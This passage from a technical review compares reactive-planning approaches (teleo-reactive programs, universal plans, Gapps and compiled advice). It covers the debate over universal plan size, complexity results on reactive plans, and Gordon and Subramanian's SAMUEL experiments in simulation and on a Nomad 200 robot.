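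In Nilsson's scheme, the agent builds or simulates its control circuitry at run time. Calling "amble" for a particular destination creates only the circuitry needed for that destination, and the agent can discard parts it no longer uses. A system that compiles everything beforehand has to provide for every destination and detour that might arise. Nilsson's method requires continual calculation, and he acknowledges that most of the conditions the agent keeps checking are irrelevant at any given moment.

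Before the robot moves, a designer can still read the three lines of "amble" but can't know the sequence of detours, because that depends on the obstacles.

### Universal plans and Gapps

The methods closest to advice compilation prepare actions for many situations before the agent is in any of them. In *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, Schoppers (1987) gave a planner a goal but no starting state. The planner therefore couldn't commit to one course of events and had to specify a suitable reaction for each situation it anticipated. Schoppers described the result as a compact representation of every classical plan for the goal. The environment's behaviour determines which part of it the robot carries out.

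In the box example, a single universal plan would contain the routes past the left and right sides of the box, and the direct route for when there is no box. A planner could generate this plan automatically from descriptions of the robot's actions. Kaelbling thought such plans would be too large for practical use, and other researchers developed this objection further.

Kaelbling's own language, Gapps, asks more of the programmer. Its rules reduce one goal to more specific goals until only actions remain, and a compiler turns them into a parallel program, a circuit that can test many conditions at once. Kaelbling and Rosenschein (1990), in *Action and Planning in Embedded Agents*, give a rule for reaching a place *p*. Without its error tolerances, it amounts to this:

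achieve *at(p)*: if not facing *p*, achieve *facing(p)*; otherwise achieve *moved-toward(p)*

Suppose the programmer adds that the robot can achieve *facing(p)* by turning left and *moved-toward(p)* by driving forward. To compile the goal "be at the target", Gapps does the following:

1. It matches the goal with the rule and replaces *p* by the target.
2. It reduces "facing the target" to "turn left".
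3. It reduces "moved toward the target" to "drive forward".
4. It attaches the test from the rule to each action.

The result is a program of two condition–action pairs:

{(not facing the target, turn left), (facing the target, drive forward)}

The compiler can combine this program with programs for other goals. Suppose the robot must also avoid crashing, and the programmer's rule for this is to turn left when a box is close ahead and otherwise allow any action. Gapps combines each pair from one program with each pair from the other and keeps the combinations in which the actions are compatible:

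| Facing the target? | Box close ahead? | To reach the target | To avoid crashing | Combined action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Turn left | Anything | Turn left |
| Yes | No | Drive forward | Anything | Drive forward |
| No | Yes | Turn left | Turn left | Turn left |
| Yes | Yes | Drive forward | Turn left | None |

The robot has no action in the last case, when a box is between it and its target. Gapps lets a programmer resolve such conflicts by ranking the goals. If avoiding a crash comes first, the robot temporarily drops the goal of reaching the target and turns left.

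This does not get the robot past the box. Once it has turned, it no longer faces the target or the box, so it keeps turning left until it faces the target again. The box is then ahead of it again, and the robot repeats the same turn.

Kaelbling and Rosenschein prove that the actions their compiler selects lead to the stated goal, but their minimum requirement for "leads to" is weak. For a goal of achievement, an action need only be consistent with the goal eventually becoming true. Every left turn meets this requirement, since the robot could still reach the target later. They acknowledge that the definition may seem too weak, but they found it difficult to define progress in a way that suits all domains, so they let designers strengthen the definition for a particular domain.

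Gapps can also produce something like a universal plan. Kaelbling and Rosenschein wrote a general rule that searches backwards from a goal for situations in which one action would achieve it, then for situations one action further back. They applied it to three blocks, with the goal of getting block *a* on *b* and *b* on *c* before time 2. One of the rules it produced puts *a* on *b* when *b* is already on *c* and both *a* and *b* are clear. Another lets the agent put *a* on the table in the same arrangement, if enough time remains to move it onto *b* afterwards. The program has no action for arrangements that need more than two moves.

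Gordon and Subramanian claim that their method differs from those of Schoppers and Kaelbling in two ways. It includes an explicit notion of what is operational, which they took from explanation-based learning, and it refines the rules after compiling them.

The first difference is smaller than it may sound, because a Gapps programmer also has to finish with tests and actions that the robot can carry out. However, the programmer must choose those tests when writing the rules. Gordon and Subramanian's compiler uses its list of sensors and actions to determine where to stop, so a designer who adds a sensor doesn't have to rewrite the definitions.

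The two approaches differ more clearly in refinement. Kaelbling and Rosenschein mention that an agent might learn new reduction rules, but Gordon and Subramanian made learning from the results of action a stage of their system. Their agent may therefore end up using different rules from those a designer examines after compilation.

### One description or two?

Kaelbling and Rosenschein also show that an interpreter can apply Gapps rules while the robot is acting, without compiling them first. The compiler has to keep both branches of an "if" because the condition can't be tested until the robot is acting. The interpreter tests the condition immediately and follows one branch. The compiler's output contains the whole table above, but if the robot isn't facing the target and there is no box, the interpreter returns only "turn left". For the same readings, both methods allow the same actions.

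This supports a more general argument from situated-automata theory, which models an agent and its environment as two interacting machines. In *Integrating planning and reactive control* (1989), Rosenschein and Kaelbling argue that the distinction between planned and reactive behaviour depends largely on the observer. A system that seems to compute plans can be redescribed as one that responds to situations, and vice versa.

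A planner can be redescribed as a set of "reactive rules" if everything in its memory, including its unfinished search, counts as part of the situation. One rule might be that if the search has reached a certain point and the box is on the right, the planner continues searching and keeps its wheels still. With enough such rules, one could describe everything the planner does without using the word "plan".

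Going in the other direction requires a way to attribute information and goals to a circuit that contains no sentences. Kaelbling and Rosenschein define information by correlation. A variable *x* in the machine carries the information that *p* if *p* is true in every state of the world in which *x* has its present value. For example, if a wire in the robot is on only when a box is close and to the right, then whenever the wire is on it carries the information that a box is there, even though the machine does not contain the sentence "there is a box". They define goals similarly. A variable *x* has the goal *p* if it carries the information that *p* implies one fixed top-level goal.

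They can then write the same behaviour in two ways. Let *i* be the agent's information, *g₀* its fixed goals, and *extract* a function that works out what the agent should currently pursue:

f(i) = f′(extract(i, g₀), i)

An agent can map information directly to action, or it can first select a goal and then act on it. An observer who sees only the information going in and the actions coming out can't tell which of these the agent does.

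Under this definition of information, however, if noise sometimes turns the wire on when there is no box, the wire does not carry the information that a box is there, even if it is usually reliable. Gordon and Subramanian's robot sometimes mistook two boxes four feet apart for a wall. Saying what such a robot "knows" is therefore an idealization, whether it plans or follows rules.

Vera and Simon (1993) also rejected a sharp division, but from the side of traditional artificial intelligence. They argued that the systems usually offered as examples of "situated action", behaviour that arises from direct interaction with the surroundings, use symbols and representations throughout. They doubted that systems making only limited use of these would extend to complex tasks. If they are right, compiled rules still contain representations. For example, when a compiler replaces "the pursuer is slow"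 with a range of speeds, that range still describes the world.

### When the reasoning happens and who can see the result

The redescription argument shows that one machine can have two accurate descriptions, but two machines given the same advice may still behave differently. A planner that takes 34 seconds still takes 34 seconds when described as a set of reactions, and the box can move in that time. Kaelbling requires a Gapps program to compute within a small fixed time, while ordinary planning has no such limit.

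An agent can prepare rules for possible states and also plan from its current one. Kaelbling and Rosenschein sketch a Gapps program for a robot that has to be in a certain room by a certain time. If its planner has found a route, the robot takes the first step. If there is no route yet and time is running out, it drives toward the room. Otherwise it waits. The planner runs alongside these rules, so the robot can still respond when the search is slow.

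The two approaches can also differ in their use of memory. Gordon and Subramanian's rules use only current readings, while a planner can remember a box that has gone out of sight. But compiled rules can also test remembered information if a separate component of the agent stores it. Gapps programs receive their input from such a component, and Nilsson's robots kept a model of their surroundings.

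The systems also differ in what a designer can examine before the agent first acts:

| System | When it does the main reasoning | What a designer can read beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| STRIPS-style planner | After the agent meets the situation | The goal and descriptions of the actions |
| Theo-Agent | The first time a kind of situation occurs | The goals and descriptions of the actions; rules appear with experience |
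| Sonja | When the instruction arrives during play | The rules for playing, but not how an instruction will apply |
| Instructo-Soar | When the instructor describes a real or imagined situation | The rules from instructions already given |
| Teleo-reactive program | Mostly when somebody writes it; the details during the run | The general program, but not the values it will use |
| Universal plan | Before the run | The reaction to each anticipated situation |
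| Gapps, compiled | Before the run | The conditions and their actions |
| Advice compiler | Before the run | The reactive rules, before learning changes them |

The robot that turned in circles shows why it is useful to see the compiled table before the robot acts. A designer could see from the four rows that the robot has no way past a box between it and the target. An interpreter with the same rules would have the same fault, but it would not produce the last row until the robot was facing the box. The designer could still find the fault in the original rules, but would have to work out how they combine.

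A designer can also test a planner before use by giving it imagined states and recording the action it chooses in each. To learn what the planner would do in every state, the designer would have to test them all, and the resulting record would be a universal plan.

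## The cost of preparing for every situation

A record of what to do in every state can be far too large to store. Matthew Ginsberg made this objection in *Universal Planning* in 1989. He argued that the agent could not store the record even if working it out beforehand took no effort.

### Counting plans and circuits

Suppose the robot has three yes-or-no sensors, which detect whether a box is close, whether the box is on the right, and whether the robot is facing the target. If every combination can occur, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 situations. Suppose the robot also has a single action, which it either performs or doesn't. A universal plan specifies one of these two options for each situation, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible plans.

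In general, n yes-or-no sensors give 2^n situations. Ginsberg treats each of the agent's a actions as a switch that can be on or off, so each situation has 2^a possible settings. The number of possible plans is therefore (2^a)^(2^n).

| | 3 sensors | 20 sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Situations | 8 | 1,048,576 |
| Plans with one action | 256 | 2^1,048,576, a number with 315,653 digits |
| Plans with two actions | 65,536 | 4^1,048,576, a number with 631,306 digits |

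If a plan lists an action for every combination of readings from three on/off sensors, it has eight rows, and a designer could write it on a card. With twenty sensors it has over a million rows, and each additional sensor doubles that number.

An agent doesn't always need the whole table, though. If the robot should turn left whenever a box is close and on the right, one line covers that case whatever the other eighteen sensors read. Ginsberg therefore asked how small the most compact description of a plan could be. He took the description to be a circuit built from gates, each with two inputs and one output, and counted the possible circuits. A gate can be any of 16 types. A circuit of g gates has 2g gate inputs and a actuators to connect, and each of them can connect to any of the g gates or n sensors. There are therefore at most

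16^g × (g + n)^(2g + a)

circuits of that size.

Each circuit expresses only one plan. With twenty sensors and one action, there are 2^1,048,576 plans, but the formula allows only roughly 2^306,000 circuits of 10,000 gates, so almost none of the plans has a circuit that small. The number of circuits equals the number of plans at about 31,000 gates, or about 59,000 with a twenty-first sensor. Ginsberg puts the requirement "on the order of" 2^n gates, which is too high for twenty sensors, but he is right that it grows exponentially.

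The number of possible actions hardly affects the size of the circuit. A circuit that only decides whether to act still needs this many gates, so an agent can't make its circuit much smaller by being less precise about its actions, for example by moving 1.5 inches where the best plan requires 1.6.

Ginsberg assumes that the sensors are independent, so every combination of readings is a possible situation. Real sensors often aren't independent. If the robot had one sensor for "the box is on the left" and another for "the box is on the right", a single box could never trigger both, so one of the four combinations of readings would be impossible.

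He also assumes that the readings are enough to determine the right action. This was not true of Gordon and Subramanian's simulated agents, whose sensors rounded their values, so many different states produced the same readings. If two of those states require different actions, even a complete table will be wrong in one of them.

### Why a particular plan can be small

Ginsberg's count includes every possible plan, and most of these are useless jumbles of lefts and rights. David Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, objected that the same counting argument applies to any computation. Vision, for example, would be impossible because the work would grow exponentially with the number of pixels. Vision is possible because images have structure that a program can exploit, and Chapman expected the relation between what an agent perceives and what it should do to have such structure too.

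Ginsberg accepted that a particular plan could be small, but doubted that real tasks were so orderly. Schoppers had argued for preparing for surprises, using the example of a baby knocking blocks over. Ginsberg replied that if the baby kept moving his first block while he fetched the second, he might carry both together or lock the baby in the bathroom. The best choice could depend on where the baby was and whose baby it was, as well as where the blocks were.

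His other example was stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake", which has more than 9! = 362,880 possible situations. Chapman answered with Blockhead, a program written in a day that copied a stack of blocks. He showed it working with 45 blocks, which have about 10^56 arrangements, and it acted correctly in all of them with a central circuit of 152 gates. Blockhead keeps track of a few markers, such as one on the block it is copying, and ignores everything unmarked. It can therefore dig out a block without identifying the blocks on top.

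The 152 gates don't include the visual system that moves the markers, which does much of the computation. Chapman let this system read the blocks' positions directly from the simulation instead of extracting them from an image. The markers also serve as memory, so Blockhead can act differently on identical sensor readings, which an agent with only compiled rules can't do.

*In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (Schoppers, 1989) defends universal plans as a trade of space for time. Schoppers wrote that storing reactions for whole classes of situations shortens the average time an agent needs to choose a response but takes up memory. He wanted neither extreme, but favoured using more space. This trade is sensible for a robot that has a second to respond and memory to spare, though it leaves open how much memory the robot would need.

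In *Estimating Reaction Plan Size*, Schoppers (1994) rejected the assumption that sensors are independent and counted only the world states that can occur. If there are w of them, the size of an average plan grows in proportion to w/log w. In a world of N blocks, w is about N^N, but the universal plans he examined grew only as N^3. For nine blocks, N^N is about 387 million and w/log w (using base 2) is about 14 million, while N^3 is 729. These are growth rates, so they don't give the size of any particular plan. Schoppers attributed the slower growth to the plans' use of variables. A rule such as "if some block x is on top of the block you need, move x to the table" works for every block that x could be.

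The counting argument also applies to Ginsberg's own alternative, letting the agent plan at run time. A planning program is a finite description too, and most arbitrary plans have no short program that computes them. Ginsberg saw this difficulty and answered that people seem able to solve planning problems by working out what to do, and that a machine might be able to copy their methods. This is reasonable, but it relies on the world having structure, and a compiler can rely on that too, so counting alone gives no reason to prefer a planner.

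### Small, fast and complete

A stronger objection concerns tasks that can be described briefly but whose solutions may take a long time to find. Peter Jonsson and Bäckström studied such tasks, using STRIPS-style actions, in *On the Size of Reactive Plans* (1996). They required a universal plan to choose only actions the agent can perform in its current state, and to report success exactly when the goal holds.

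Their weakest completeness condition is *acceptance-completeness*. If the goal is reachable from the agent's current state, following the plan must get the agent there in a finite number of steps. The route can be as roundabout as you like, and the plan doesn't have to recognize when the goal is unreachable. The Gapps robot that kept turning left fails this condition if there is a way round the box, because it will never take it.

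Jonsson and Bäckström then asked whether such plans could also be small and fast, meaning that the plan's size, its working memory and the time it takes to choose an action must all be polynomial in the size of the task description. A polynomial quantity grows no faster than some fixed power of that size, such as its cube. Doubling the description multiplies a quantity that grows as the cube by eight, while a quantity that grows as 2^n, where n is the number of sensors, doubles with each added sensor.

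They proved that universal plans for STRIPS tasks cannot in general be small, fast and acceptance-complete all at once unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. The polynomial hierarchy is an infinite series of classes of problems, and most theorists believe that each level contains problems harder than any in the levels below. A collapse would mean that all the classes above some level are the same. Nobody has ruled out a collapse, so the theorem is conditional.

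The proof uses a standard hard problem called 3SAT. A 3SAT puzzle has n variables, each true or false, and a list of clauses such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The question is whether some choice of values satisfies every clause. Jonsson and Bäckström turn this into a planning task:

- The agent can set each variable to true or to false, but cannot change it afterwards.
- It can tick off a clause once one of the variables in it has a value that satisfies the clause.
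- The goal is to have ticked off every clause that can be written with n variables.
- For a particular puzzle, the clauses that don't appear in it are already ticked at the start.

All puzzles with n variables therefore have the same actions and goal and differ only in their starting state, so a single universal plan has to handle all of them. No run can take more than 8n^3 + 2n steps, which is 64,040 for twenty variables. If the plan were small and fast, following it would quickly show whether a given puzzle has a solution. Richard Karp and Richard Lipton had already shown that the polynomial hierarchy would collapse if small, precomputed aids made problems of this kind quick to solve.

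The proof matters for precompilation because it holds no matter how long the plan takes to prepare. Giving the compiler more time can't produce a plan that meets all the requirements, because no such plan exists.

The problem becomes easy without the limit on size, because a table with an entry for every state, arranged as a decision tree, gives an answer quickly, though it is exponentially large. It is also easy without the limit on time, because a planner can find the shortest route to the goal, take the first step and then plan again from the new state. The planner needs little memory, but each step may take exponentially long.

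The planner has to look for the shortest route. Suppose the goal is to switch on a lamp, and the room also has a fan. A planner that accepts longer routes might produce "switch the fan off, then the lamp on" when the fan is running and "switch the fan on, then the lamp on" when it isn't. Both plans would work if the agent carried them out in full, but if it makes a new plan after every step, it will switch the fan on and off forever.

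Jonsson and Bäckström warned against reading their result too negatively. It rules out efficient universal plans for arbitrary problems, but a small, fast and complete universal plan exists wherever a program can find shortest plans in polynomial time. They also thought universal plans very likely have great advantages in rapidly changing environments.

In a later paper with Patrik Haslum, *Towards Efficient Universal Planning*, Jonsson and Bäckström let the plan make random choices. They found that this doesn't help with planning problems in general, but that a restricted class of problems has randomized plans that are small, fast and complete in a probabilistic sense. "Fast" means that the plan chooses each action quickly, though the agent may still need a great many actions. In their experiments, neither their randomized planner nor a conventional one was consistently faster.

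### What sixteen rules can cover

The theorem would make advice compilation unworkable if compiled rules had to lead the agent to the goal from every state where that is possible. Suppose the boxes form a dead end with the target behind it. An acceptance-complete plan must get the robot out of the dead end and around the boxes to the target. The navigation advice doesn't cover dead ends, so rules that implement it faithfully could repeatedly send the robot back towards the target and into the dead end.

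Ginsberg's criticism also does not extend to preparing for only some situations. He wrote that he would not try to argue against planning for "all the reasonably likely contingencies", or even for the vaguely likely ones. In *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (1989), he distinguished plans that specify an action in every situation from stored plans that do so only in some. Compiled advice is closer to a stored plan because it covers only the situations the adviser had in mind.

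It can do this with few rules because the rules are general. Gordon and Subramanian report over 25 million distinct combinations of sensor values in the chase, about as many as 25 independent yes-or-no sensors would produce. By Schoppers's formula, an average plan for that many states would have a size of about a million, whereas the compiler produced sixteen rules.

This doesn't contradict Ginsberg, since his count allows a small minority of plans to be simple, and the advice described one of these. It doesn't show that the simple plan is the best, and the agent that followed it did not always escape. A more refined plan might need many more rules. If a designer divides speed, range and bearing into two parts each, there are 8 cases to cover, and dividing them into ten parts each gives 1,000. Dividing the readings of all six of the agent's sensors into ten parts each gives a million.

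### The time it takes to compile

A small set of rules can still take a long time to find. Gordon and Subramanian had not analysed the computational complexity of their compiler, but they expected its worst-case running time to be exponential in the size of its inputs, because any STRIPS planning problem can be turned into a compilation problem. A compiler that was always fast could therefore solve every STRIPS planning problem quickly.

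The growth comes from trying every rule that matches. If two background rules match at each step back from the goal, the compiler has 2 branches to follow after one step, 1,024 after ten and more than a million after twenty. In the chase, the derivation from "slow the pursuer" to "turn hard" took only two steps, each using one background rule, so it was far from the worst case.

Gordon and Subramanian proposed to investigate three ways to reduce the cost:

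- **Compile likely advice first.** The adviser would attach a likelihood to each piece of advice, so that the agent could decide what to compile first when time is short.
- **Make the advice less abstract when there is less time.** "Turn away from a close box" is nearer to an executable rule than "avoid obstacles", so it takes less work to translate.
- **Run the compiler in parallel.** Several processors would share the work.

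Compiling likely advice first fits well with Ginsberg's exemption for likely contingencies, but a robot's most important advice may be about something it seldom meets, such as a staircase. Less abstract advice saves time by leaving some of the translation to the person, who then has to know more about the robot, which McCarthy wanted to avoid. Parallel processing gives only limited help. If each extra step doubles the work, a thousand processors allow about ten more steps in the same time.

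Slow compilation also makes it harder for a designer to change the agent's behaviour. If compiling takes an afternoon, the designer can't correct the definition of "avoid" and run the agent again the same morning.

### What happens in a gap

Covering only part of the state space leaves gaps, and an embedded agent must still act when it reaches one. Ginsberg describes Nilsson's solution, which was to let a stored plan recommend "plan" as an action. Jonsson and Bäckström's universal plans can output a special symbol for states they cannot handle. Gordon and Subramanian's random rule keeps the agent moving without a planner or extra knowledge.

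A random turn is tolerable in a simulation where a collision does no harm, and it may be better than waiting for a planner while the pursuer closes in. But in an unforeseen state, the agent has no direction from the designer, who can predict only that each of the nine possible turns has a one in nine chance. Editing the existing advice won't change what the agent does there unless the edit happens to extend a rule to that state.

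The random rule can also hide gaps in the advice. If the agent stopped and reported that no rule applied, the designer would know advice was missing. An agent that turns at random may get past the obstacle by luck, and somebody watching the run would see nothing wrong.

The random rule may also compete with the compiled advice in states where the advice applies. In the program that runs the rules, every rule that matches the current state bids to have its action performed, and a rule with no conditions matches every state. Rules that match only partly can bid too, so in a gap the agent may follow a rule intended for a similar situation.

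An unforeseen state can still match one of the agent's rules. Ginsberg pointed out that an agent can effectively recognize the situations in which its stored plan is wrong only if somebody has labelled them beforehand. For example, the rule that would turn the robot towards a wall beside a box still matches the readings even though the designer never considered the wall, so the agent has no sign that anything is missing.

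## What the compiled rules achieved in tests

The program that runs the rules determines what the agent does when several rules match a situation or none does. Gordon and Subramanian used SAMUEL, a system that Grefenstette and colleagues built at the US Naval Research Laboratory. SAMUEL applies a set of rules and can improve them by trial and error. The Informatica paper reports tests with and without this learning in two simulated tasks, and without it on a robot.

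### How SAMUEL chooses between rules

At each step, SAMUEL chooses an action as follows:

1. It scores every rule by how well the rule's conditions match the current sensor readings, and keeps the rules with the highest score.
2. It gives each action that these rules recommend a bid equal to the strength of the strongest rule recommending it. A rule's strength is an estimate of how well things turn out when the agent uses it.
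3. It picks one of the actions at random, in proportion to the bids.

Suppose one rule with a strength of 0.8 recommends turning left, and three rules with strengths of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1 recommend turning right. The bids are 0.8 for left and 0.2 for right, so the agent turns left 80 per cent of the time. The two extra rules for turning right do not affect the bid. Grefenstette and colleagues designed the bidding this way so that many weak rules could not combine to produce a high bid for a bad action.

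The compiled rules all start at the maximum strength of 1.0. If two of them recommend different actions, the agent is at first equally likely to take either.

The scoring can also lead the agent to follow a rule that doesn't fully apply, because Grefenstette and colleagues define a rule's score as the number of its conditions that hold. Suppose the pursuer is fast, close and on the left. The rule for turning hard has two conditions, "fast" and "close", and both hold. The rule for approaching a distant pursuer on the left has three, "fast", "not close" and "left", and two of them hold. Both rules score two, so the agent may follow the second and act as if the pursuer were still far away.

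By this count, the random rule scores zero because it has no conditions, so it can win only when no other rule matches anything. But the same 1990 paper also describes the score as the number of *sensors* a rule matches, and a rule that ignores a sensor could count as matching it. The random rule would then always have the top score and compete with the advice at every step. The Informatica paper doesn't say which count its tests used.

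### Learning from the end of an episode

SAMUEL divides its experience into episodes, such as one complete chase, and gets feedback only when each one ends. A part of the program called the critic then assigns a payoff. *Using a Genetic Algorithm to Learn Behaviors for Autonomous Vehicles* (Schultz and Grefenstette, 1992) gives the formula for a version of the navigation task in which an underwater vehicle crosses a minefield. The payoff is 1 if the vehicle reaches its target. Otherwise it is 50/(50 + *d*), where *d* is the remaining distance, so a vehicle lost 450 units from the target receives 0.1.

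SAMUEL then adjusts the strength of every rule that recommended an action the agent took during the episode. In its simplest form, the adjustment is

new strength = (1 − c) × old strength + c × payoff

where c is a small fraction. If c is 0.1, a rule with a strength of 0.5 goes up to 0.55 after a success and down to 0.46 after a payoff of 0.1. The full version also lowers the strength of rules whose payoffs vary a lot, so of two rules with the same average payoff, the more consistent one bids higher.

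This method assigns credit crudely, because a pointless turn early in a successful escape gets as much as the turn that saved the agent. It relies on pointless turns also occurring in failed episodes, so that their strength settles at a lower level.

### Breeding whole rule sets

Changing strengths affects how often the agent uses a rule but doesn't change the rule itself. SAMUEL creates new rules by running its genetic algorithm on a population of complete rule sets. Gordon and Subramanian used 100 sets and ran the algorithm for 100 generations. In each generation, SAMUEL tests every set in simulation. Sets with higher average payoffs get more offspring, and sets that do much worse than average get none.

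The offspring differ from their parents in several ways:

- **Crossover** deals out the rules of two parent sets to two new sets. It keeps each rule whole and tries to keep together rules that fired one after another in a successful episode.
- **Mutation** makes a random change to a rule. For example, it may change a range condition from 500–1000 to 200–1000, or replace a 45-degree turn with a 90-degree turn the other way.
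- **Specialization** makes a narrower version of a general rule that fired in a successful episode. If the random rule turned the plane 90 degrees with the missile 500 units away at 6 o'clock, the new rule might recommend that turn for ranges of 300–1000 and bearings from 3 to 9 o'clock.
- **Generalization** widens a rule that matched only partly but fired in a successful episode.

In the tests with advice, all 100 rule sets started identical, each containing the compiled rules and the random rule. In the comparison runs, each set started with only the random rule. Crossover can't produce anything new from two identical parents, so the first new rules had to come from the other operators. Specialization and generalization need successful episodes, and an agent with useful advice has more of them at the start. This is probably one reason advice sped up learning.

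### Escaping the pursuer

Gordon and Subramanian first tested the sixteen compiled chase rules with noise-free sensors and without the genetic algorithm. They compared these rules with the random rule alone, over 1,000 episodes at each level of difficulty. The level was the distance at which the pursuer counted as having caught the agent, so the agent had to stay twice as far away at level 200 as at level 100.

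| Difficulty | Success with compiled rules, compared with random action |
|---|---|
| 80 to 120 | About 2 times as high |
| 130 to 160 | About 4 times as high |
| 160 to 200 | About 10 times as high |

All the differences were statistically significant. Random action succeeds less often as the difficulty increases, so the growing ratio doesn't mean that the advice worked better in harder chases. An agent that escapes only 10 per cent of the time still does ten times as well as one that escapes 1 per cent of the time.

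These figures may also include some learning. Gordon and Subramanian report leaving out only SAMUEL's genetic algorithm, but the part of the system that applies the rules also adjusts their strengths. If those adjustments stayed on, the agent may have followed different rules most often by the end of 1,000 episodes than at the beginning.

For the tests with learning, the researchers fixed the difficulty at 100, an arbitrary choice, and added noise to the sensors with a standard deviation of 5 per cent of each sensor's range. On the 1990 scale, that is 75 units for distance, so a pursuer 700 units away could easily register as beyond 750, the limit of "close".

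Every five generations, the researchers took the best tenth of the rule sets, tested each over 100 episodes, and picked one. They then measured its success rate on 1,000 random episodes. They repeated the whole process ten times and averaged the results. The best of many rule sets in a short trial has often just been lucky, and the longer test corrects for that.

Runs without advice took 3.5 times as many generations to reach and keep a 60 per cent success rate as runs with it. The genetic algorithm doubled the compiled rules' success rate in about ten generations, so the agent can't have escaped much more than half the time at this difficulty before learning.

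The advantage was statistically significant for the first 65 generations but not after that. Ten runs may be too few to detect a small remaining difference, but Gordon and Subramanian judged the final performance roughly equal. In this task, advice helped the agent find a good strategy sooner, but the agent eventually found one by trial and error without it.

The rules' initial strengths also mattered. Gordon and Subramanian got different results in an earlier, unpublished version of the work, and they attribute the difference to having since improved these strengths. The strengths were one of the settings that seemed to affect performance more than the numerical ranges did, so setting them badly could make good advice look poor.

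### Getting past the obstacles

In the navigation task, the agent starts in front of a field of randomly placed obstacles and must reach a fixed target before its fuel runs out. A collision ends the episode in failure. The compiler produced 42 rules from the advice to approach the target, avoid close obstacles and keep the speed high.

Random action never succeeded. With one obstacle, the agent using the compiled rules succeeded 90 per cent of the time. Its success rate fell as Gordon and Subramanian added obstacles, and beyond difficulty 80 the advice gave no benefit. Since the agent without advice never succeeded, the agent with advice must also have been failing nearly every time by then.

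Gordon and Subramanian thought different advice would probably suit the harder fields. The rules deal with one obstacle's range and bearing at a time, so turning away from one obstacle could send the agent into another. The advice to keep the speed high applies everywhere, which may be a mistake when the gaps are narrow. Gordon and Subramanian were working on a way to find the situations in which advice helps, so they could add the missing conditions to that advice.

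With learning, noisy sensors and five obstacles, the effect of the advice was much larger than in the chase:

| | Chase | Navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Capture distance of 100 | Five obstacles |
| Success rate used to measure learning speed | 60% | 95% |
| Speed-up from advice, in generations | 3.5 times | 18 times |
| Late in learning | No significant difference | 99% or more with advice, at most 97% without |

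The speed-up of 18 is approximate. If it comes from the measurements taken every five generations, the only numbers of generations that fit are 5 with advice and 90 without. The runs with advice could have reached the chosen success rate anywhere from the first generation to the fifth. The speed-ups also depend on the chosen success rates, which Gordon and Subramanian set empirically. If they had chosen 98 per cent for navigation, they could not have calculated a speed-up, because the runs without advice never reached that rate.

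The final difference of two percentage points matters because at 99 per cent the agent fails at most once in 100 trips, while at 97 per cent it fails three times. All the differences in this test were significant, but the runs without advice might have caught up later. Gordon and Subramanian planned longer runs to find out.

The test also used five obstacles, which is close to the easy end of the scale, where the compiled rules already worked well. It doesn't show whether advice would still speed up learning in a crowded field, where the same rules were useless by themselves. The rules might even slow learning there by giving all 100 rule sets the same flaws.

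### From the simulator to a robot

Gordon and Subramanian trained and tested the learning agents in the same simulator. Grefenstette and colleagues had found that SAMUEL's learned rules exploit a simulator's peculiarities. In some of their tests, the missile always started at the same distance and speed and headed straight for the plane. The resulting rules did well under those conditions but much worse when the starting values varied by up to 20 per cent. This may be because SAMUEL could reward a plan that relied on timing, such as waiting three steps and then turning hard right, which works only if the missile always starts at the same speed.

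They found the same pattern with noise. Rules learned with perfect sensors did badly with noisy ones, but rules learned with noisy sensors did just as well with perfect ones. They concluded that a training simulator should vary more than the real setting, even though this slows learning. Adding noise was sensible by this standard, but success in the simulator doesn't guarantee success elsewhere.

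The only test outside a simulator used a Nomad 200, a wheeled robot. *Learning Action Models as Reactive Behaviors* (Schultz and Grefenstette, 1993) describes the laboratory's two Nomad 200s. Each has a ring of sixteen sonar sensors with a range of 17 to 250 inches and a ring of sixteen infrared sensors with a range of up to 24 inches.

Gordon and Subramanian recompiled the navigation advice for the robot's sensors. The robot had to get past three large boxes to a point on the other side of a room, and it succeeded about a third of the time.

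The compiled rules had not been refined by learning, so they had no built-in tolerance for noise. The width of the sonar beams probably explains why the robot sometimes mistook two boxes for a wall. Each beam covers 22.5 degrees, so ten feet away it is about four feet across and can hit two boxes four feet apart at once. The rules treat whatever the sensor detects as the obstacle, so they steer the robot away from a gap it could have used.

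A success rate of a third is encouraging for rules that came from general advice, but it is weak evidence. Gordon and Subramanian don't report the number of runs, and three successes in nine tries would be much weaker evidence than thirty in ninety. They also don't report how the failures happened, so it isn't clear whether the sensors, the numerical ranges or the advice caused them. They had adjusted some of the ranges by hand, so the result depends on their tuning as well as the compiler's output. They judged success with the random rule alone "extremely unlikely" but give no measured rate for comparison.

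Their next step was to refine the robot's rules in a simulation of the room. Schultz and Grefenstette had similar plans for the same type of robot and noted that their simulator left out things such as communication delays and some of the real sensors' noise.

### What the comparisons leave open

Random action is a very weak baseline. In the navigation task, an agent that only turned toward the target and drove on would also beat it easily, at least with a single obstacle. The difference between 90 per cent and zero therefore doesn't show that the advice to avoid obstacles helped. Gordon and Subramanian could have tested this by removing one piece of advice at a time and compiling the rest.

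Hand-written rules would have been a more natural comparison, because the compiler was meant to replace the tedious work of writing them. The same laboratory had some. Schultz and Grefenstette started their underwater vehicle with four simple steering rules and a rule that chose its speed at random. With 25 mines, these rules succeeded 8 per cent of the time, rising to 96 per cent after 100 generations of learning. The learned rules still succeeded 91 per cent of the time when the mines drifted, but only 46 per cent when there were twice as many.

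These figures can't be compared directly with those for the compiled rules, because the underwater vehicle faced five times as many obstacles as the agent in the 1993 learning tests and had thirteen sensors instead of five. But the figures show that a few rough rules written by hand can be enough to get SAMUEL started. To show that compiling is better, researchers would have to start SAMUEL with each kind of rule in the same minefield, and compare the time people spent writing rules by hand with the time they spent on the advice and background knowledge.

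The tests also didn't include a planner that works out its actions during the task, although the need to act quickly was the main reason for compiling advice beforehand. The simulations could not have shown the advantage of acting quickly, because the simulated world advances one step only after the agent acts. A planner could take a minute over each turn without the pursuer getting any closer.

Time matters on the robot, because Schultz and Grefenstette had its navigation rules make two to four decisions a second. A planner as slow as Mitchell's, which took 34 seconds to make a simple plan, would miss at least 68 of these decisions while planning. This makes the case for compiled rules plausible, but Gordon and Subramanian didn't measure reaction times or run a planner on the robot.

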